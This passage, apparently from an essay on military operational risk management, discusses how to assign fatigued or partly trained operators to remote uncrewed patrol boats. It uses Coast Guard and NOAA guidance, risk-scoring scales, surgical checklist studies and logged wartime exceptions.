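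In the lanes at night, each boat needs about six four-minute interventions an hour, or 40% of an operator's time. Its software raises an alert at least three minutes before a collision, and the boat needs a minute to turn clear, so the operator has at least two minutes to respond. In exercises, the slowest rested operator following one boat took 90 seconds. A 40-second freeze would raise this to 130 seconds, which is 10 seconds longer than the two-minute minimum.

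| Factor | Veteran | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Passes | Passes |
| Qualification | Passes | Fails: has not shown that they can transfer control or use the emergency override |
| Rest | Fails: awake for 17 hours at the start and 21 at the end | Passes: awake for 8 hours at the start and 12 at the end |
| Time to intervene | Fails, even with one boat | Fails, and is probably slower |
| Workload with three boats | 120% | At least 120% |
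| What the boat does if the link fails | Fails: it stops in a shipping lane | Fails for the same reason |

A long watch in the dark depends on noticing small changes, the ability that sleep loss damages most, so a difficult night is a weaker reason to choose the tired veteran than many leaders would think. The newcomer is more likely to notice an unlit fishing boat, but may then send the command from a station that does not have control.

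The leader could put the newcomer and the veteran at the desk together, so that the newcomer notices trouble and the veteran knows how to respond. This works only while both are alert, and explaining each problem aloud takes up some of the two minutes. A pair also can't stop the link from freezing or the boats from stopping in a lane. Dividing the work is also risky in such waters. The Naval Safety Command's list of failures behind the *McCain* collision includes the decision to move control of the ship's speed to another station in a congested waterway.

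### Changing the task

Since neither candidate passes, alone or paired with the other, the leader has to change the task. The veteran is most useful early in the evening, before fatigue gets worse. At 7 p.m., before going to bed, the veteran watches the newcomer take control of a boat in harbour, hand it to another station, stop it and use the override.

If the newcomer did all this without prompting, one boat sails at 10 p.m. It stays two miles outside the lanes at five knots, showing its lights. The newcomer controls it from a nearby ship, over a direct radio link that did not freeze when the unit tested it that afternoon. The ship's bridge team keeps a second lookout by radar. In this quieter water, the boat needs two four-minute interventions an hour, which take up 13% of the operator's time. Alerts come at least five minutes before a collision. Allowing one minute for the turn leaves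 the newcomer four minutes to respond, and the newcomer's slowest response in the evening's drills was two minutes. If the radio fails, the boat can stop without blocking a lane, and the ship can warn anyone who comes close.

At 2 a.m. the boat ties up alongside the ship because nobody fit is available to take over. At 6 a.m. the veteran, who has now slept, can take one boat into the lanes if the direct link reaches that far. The 90-second response then fits within the two minutes available. Before the boat goes in, the unit must change its preset behaviour so that it leaves the lane before stopping. A second boat would need another operator, because it would raise the veteran's workload to 80%, above the 70% planning ceiling.

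NOAA's manual is stricter. It calls for newcomers to gain their first experience with an expert watching, and because this expert is asleep, no boat would sail until morning under that standard. Whether to depart from it for one boat in quiet water depends on how much the commander needs the patrol tonight.

The commander asked for three boats in the lanes but gets one, outside them. The leader should report this plainly. Otherwise the commander may believe the lanes are being watched and not cover the gap with an aircraft, a crewed boat or the ship's radar.

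### When to reassess

An assignment that is acceptable at 10 p.m. may no longer be acceptable at midnight. The US Coast Guard's *Risk Management (RM)* (2018), an instruction that binds the service's own units, requires them to assess risk before any hazardous operation and update the assessment if conditions change. They should also make a first assessment at the start of each day or watch. The instruction directs crews to look for changes in factors including fatigue, the nature of the mission and the environment.

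"If conditions change" is too vague for a lone operator in the middle of the night, who may not notice a gradual change or may not want to wake anyone. Specific triggers are easier to act on. For the newcomer's boat, they might be:

- a freeze of more than ten seconds, or three shorter ones in a quarter of an hour
- more than four vessels within two miles, waves above a metre, or visibility below a mile
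- a late check, a command sent to the wrong station, or an operator who feels unwell
- a new fault, a software change or the loss of the ship's radar lookout
- a warning of attack, a new patrol area, a second boat or any order that involves force.

The numbers are examples, and each unit would have to determine its own. The orders also need to specify what the boat does while people are deciding. In this case it would turn away from the lanes and head slowly toward the ship. Without such a default, the boat would continue with an assignment that may already have failed.

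### Can a score hide a fatal weakness?

Military units often combine risk factors into a single score, which can hide one very bad factor. Under the US Coast Guard's *GAR Evaluation Scale for Color-Coding the Degree of Risk*, part of a since-cancelled instruction, crews gave six elements up to ten points each, and a total of 23 or less counted as green, or low risk. A crew that scored the maximum of ten for fatigue and two for everything else would total 20, so a severely fatigued operator would still be rated low risk.

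The scale did come with an instruction to examine any element that looked unduly high. Later versions go further. The form in the USCG Auxiliary's *Risk Management forms before departure* (2020) has no total. Users rate each element low, medium or high, consider how important it is and how the elements interact, and then judge the overall risk and whether the gain justifies it. A Canadian guide for volunteer rescue boats, CCGA-Pacific's *GAR Update OTW Quick Reference* (2025), keeps the numbers but gives any specific risk to life or limb the highest score, which requires a new assessment.

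The Canadian solution is safer under pressure, because a leader who is eager to launch can rationalize circling "medium". It is safer still to check the four conditions first, as facts, and use scores only to compare assignments that pass. With a limit of 18 hours awake, an operator passes at 17 hours 50 minutes and fails 20 minutes later, though hardly anything about them has changed. A fixed limit is still useful, because the leader must ask someone else for an exception.

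### When checklists become ritual

People can also fill in a form without thinking about it. The evidence on surgical checklists is mixed. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths among surgical patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths at 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had encouraged every hospital to adopt a checklist. Both studies compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted checklists, so other changes may have affected the results. The findings may differ because staff who choose and practise a checklist use it differently from staff who only have to report completing it.

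The Navy already recommended working no more than 12 hours a day when GAO found that most of the officers it surveyed worked longer, and requiring another form would not have given them more sleep. According to the Coast Guard's 2018 instruction, the most common cause of mishaps is a lack of deliberate, systematic risk management, but investigators who know an accident happened can nearly always find something that better planning would have caught.

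Short checks that require evidence are harder to complete out of habit. An operator has to answer "When did you wake up?" with a time, but can answer "Are you fit for duty?" with a tick. A demonstration of the override takes a minute, and any failure is visible. The unit can also test the checklist by including an unsuitable assignment in an exercise and seeing whether anyone rejects it. If a unit has made 200 assignments and never turned one down, its leaders should find out whether all of them were sound or people had stopped reading the form.

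### When war forces the assignment

The hardest objection is that a commander at war may have to use whoever is available. If the only operator is exhausted and an enemy is laying mines in the strait, refusing to launch is dangerous too. The alternative may be to send a crewed boat, whose sailors are just as tired and could be killed. If a test ignores this, it will rule out launching when commanders most need to act, and they will soon stop using it.

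A commander should be able to overrule some failures openly. The Coast Guard's instruction allows risk in its missions if the expected gain justifies it. It lists five ways to deal with a risk: spread it out, transfer it, avoid it, accept it or reduce it. A commander should consider the other four before accepting a risk, as the leader in the strait did by avoiding the lanes and reducing the number of boats.

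A commander can overrule some of the four conditions more readily than others. The commander cannot make exceptions on authority, because urgency does not give an operator the lawful power to use force. A commander can accept a tired or partly trained operator for a short, limited task. If the operator cannot respond in time, the commander is in effect deciding to let the boat act alone. That decision should depend on whether the automation is good enough for that water and that mission, and the operator's presence should not count in its favour.

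It also matters who would be harmed. A commander can accept the loss of an empty boat fairly freely, but the crew of a passing ferry have not agreed to the risk. An exception should therefore be easier to get for an isolated bay than for a shipping lane.

The acceptance should be logged before the watch, in the name of the commander who wants the mission. A few lines are enough. For the night in the strait, they might record that, because of a report of minelaying, the commander accepted the veteran as operator of one boat in the lanes until midnight, even though the veteran would have been awake for up to 19 hours by then. They would also list the conditions that the boat use the ship's direct link, stay below eight knots and leave the lane if it lost contact. The permission should expire at the stated time, so that an emergency measure does not become the normal schedule.

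Recording each exception keeps the blame from falling on the operator by default and lets the next level of command count the exceptions. If one unit needs 20 in a month, it probably has too few operators for the missions it receives. But a record does not make the operator less tired, and a commander who signs exceptions every night has turned them into another formality.
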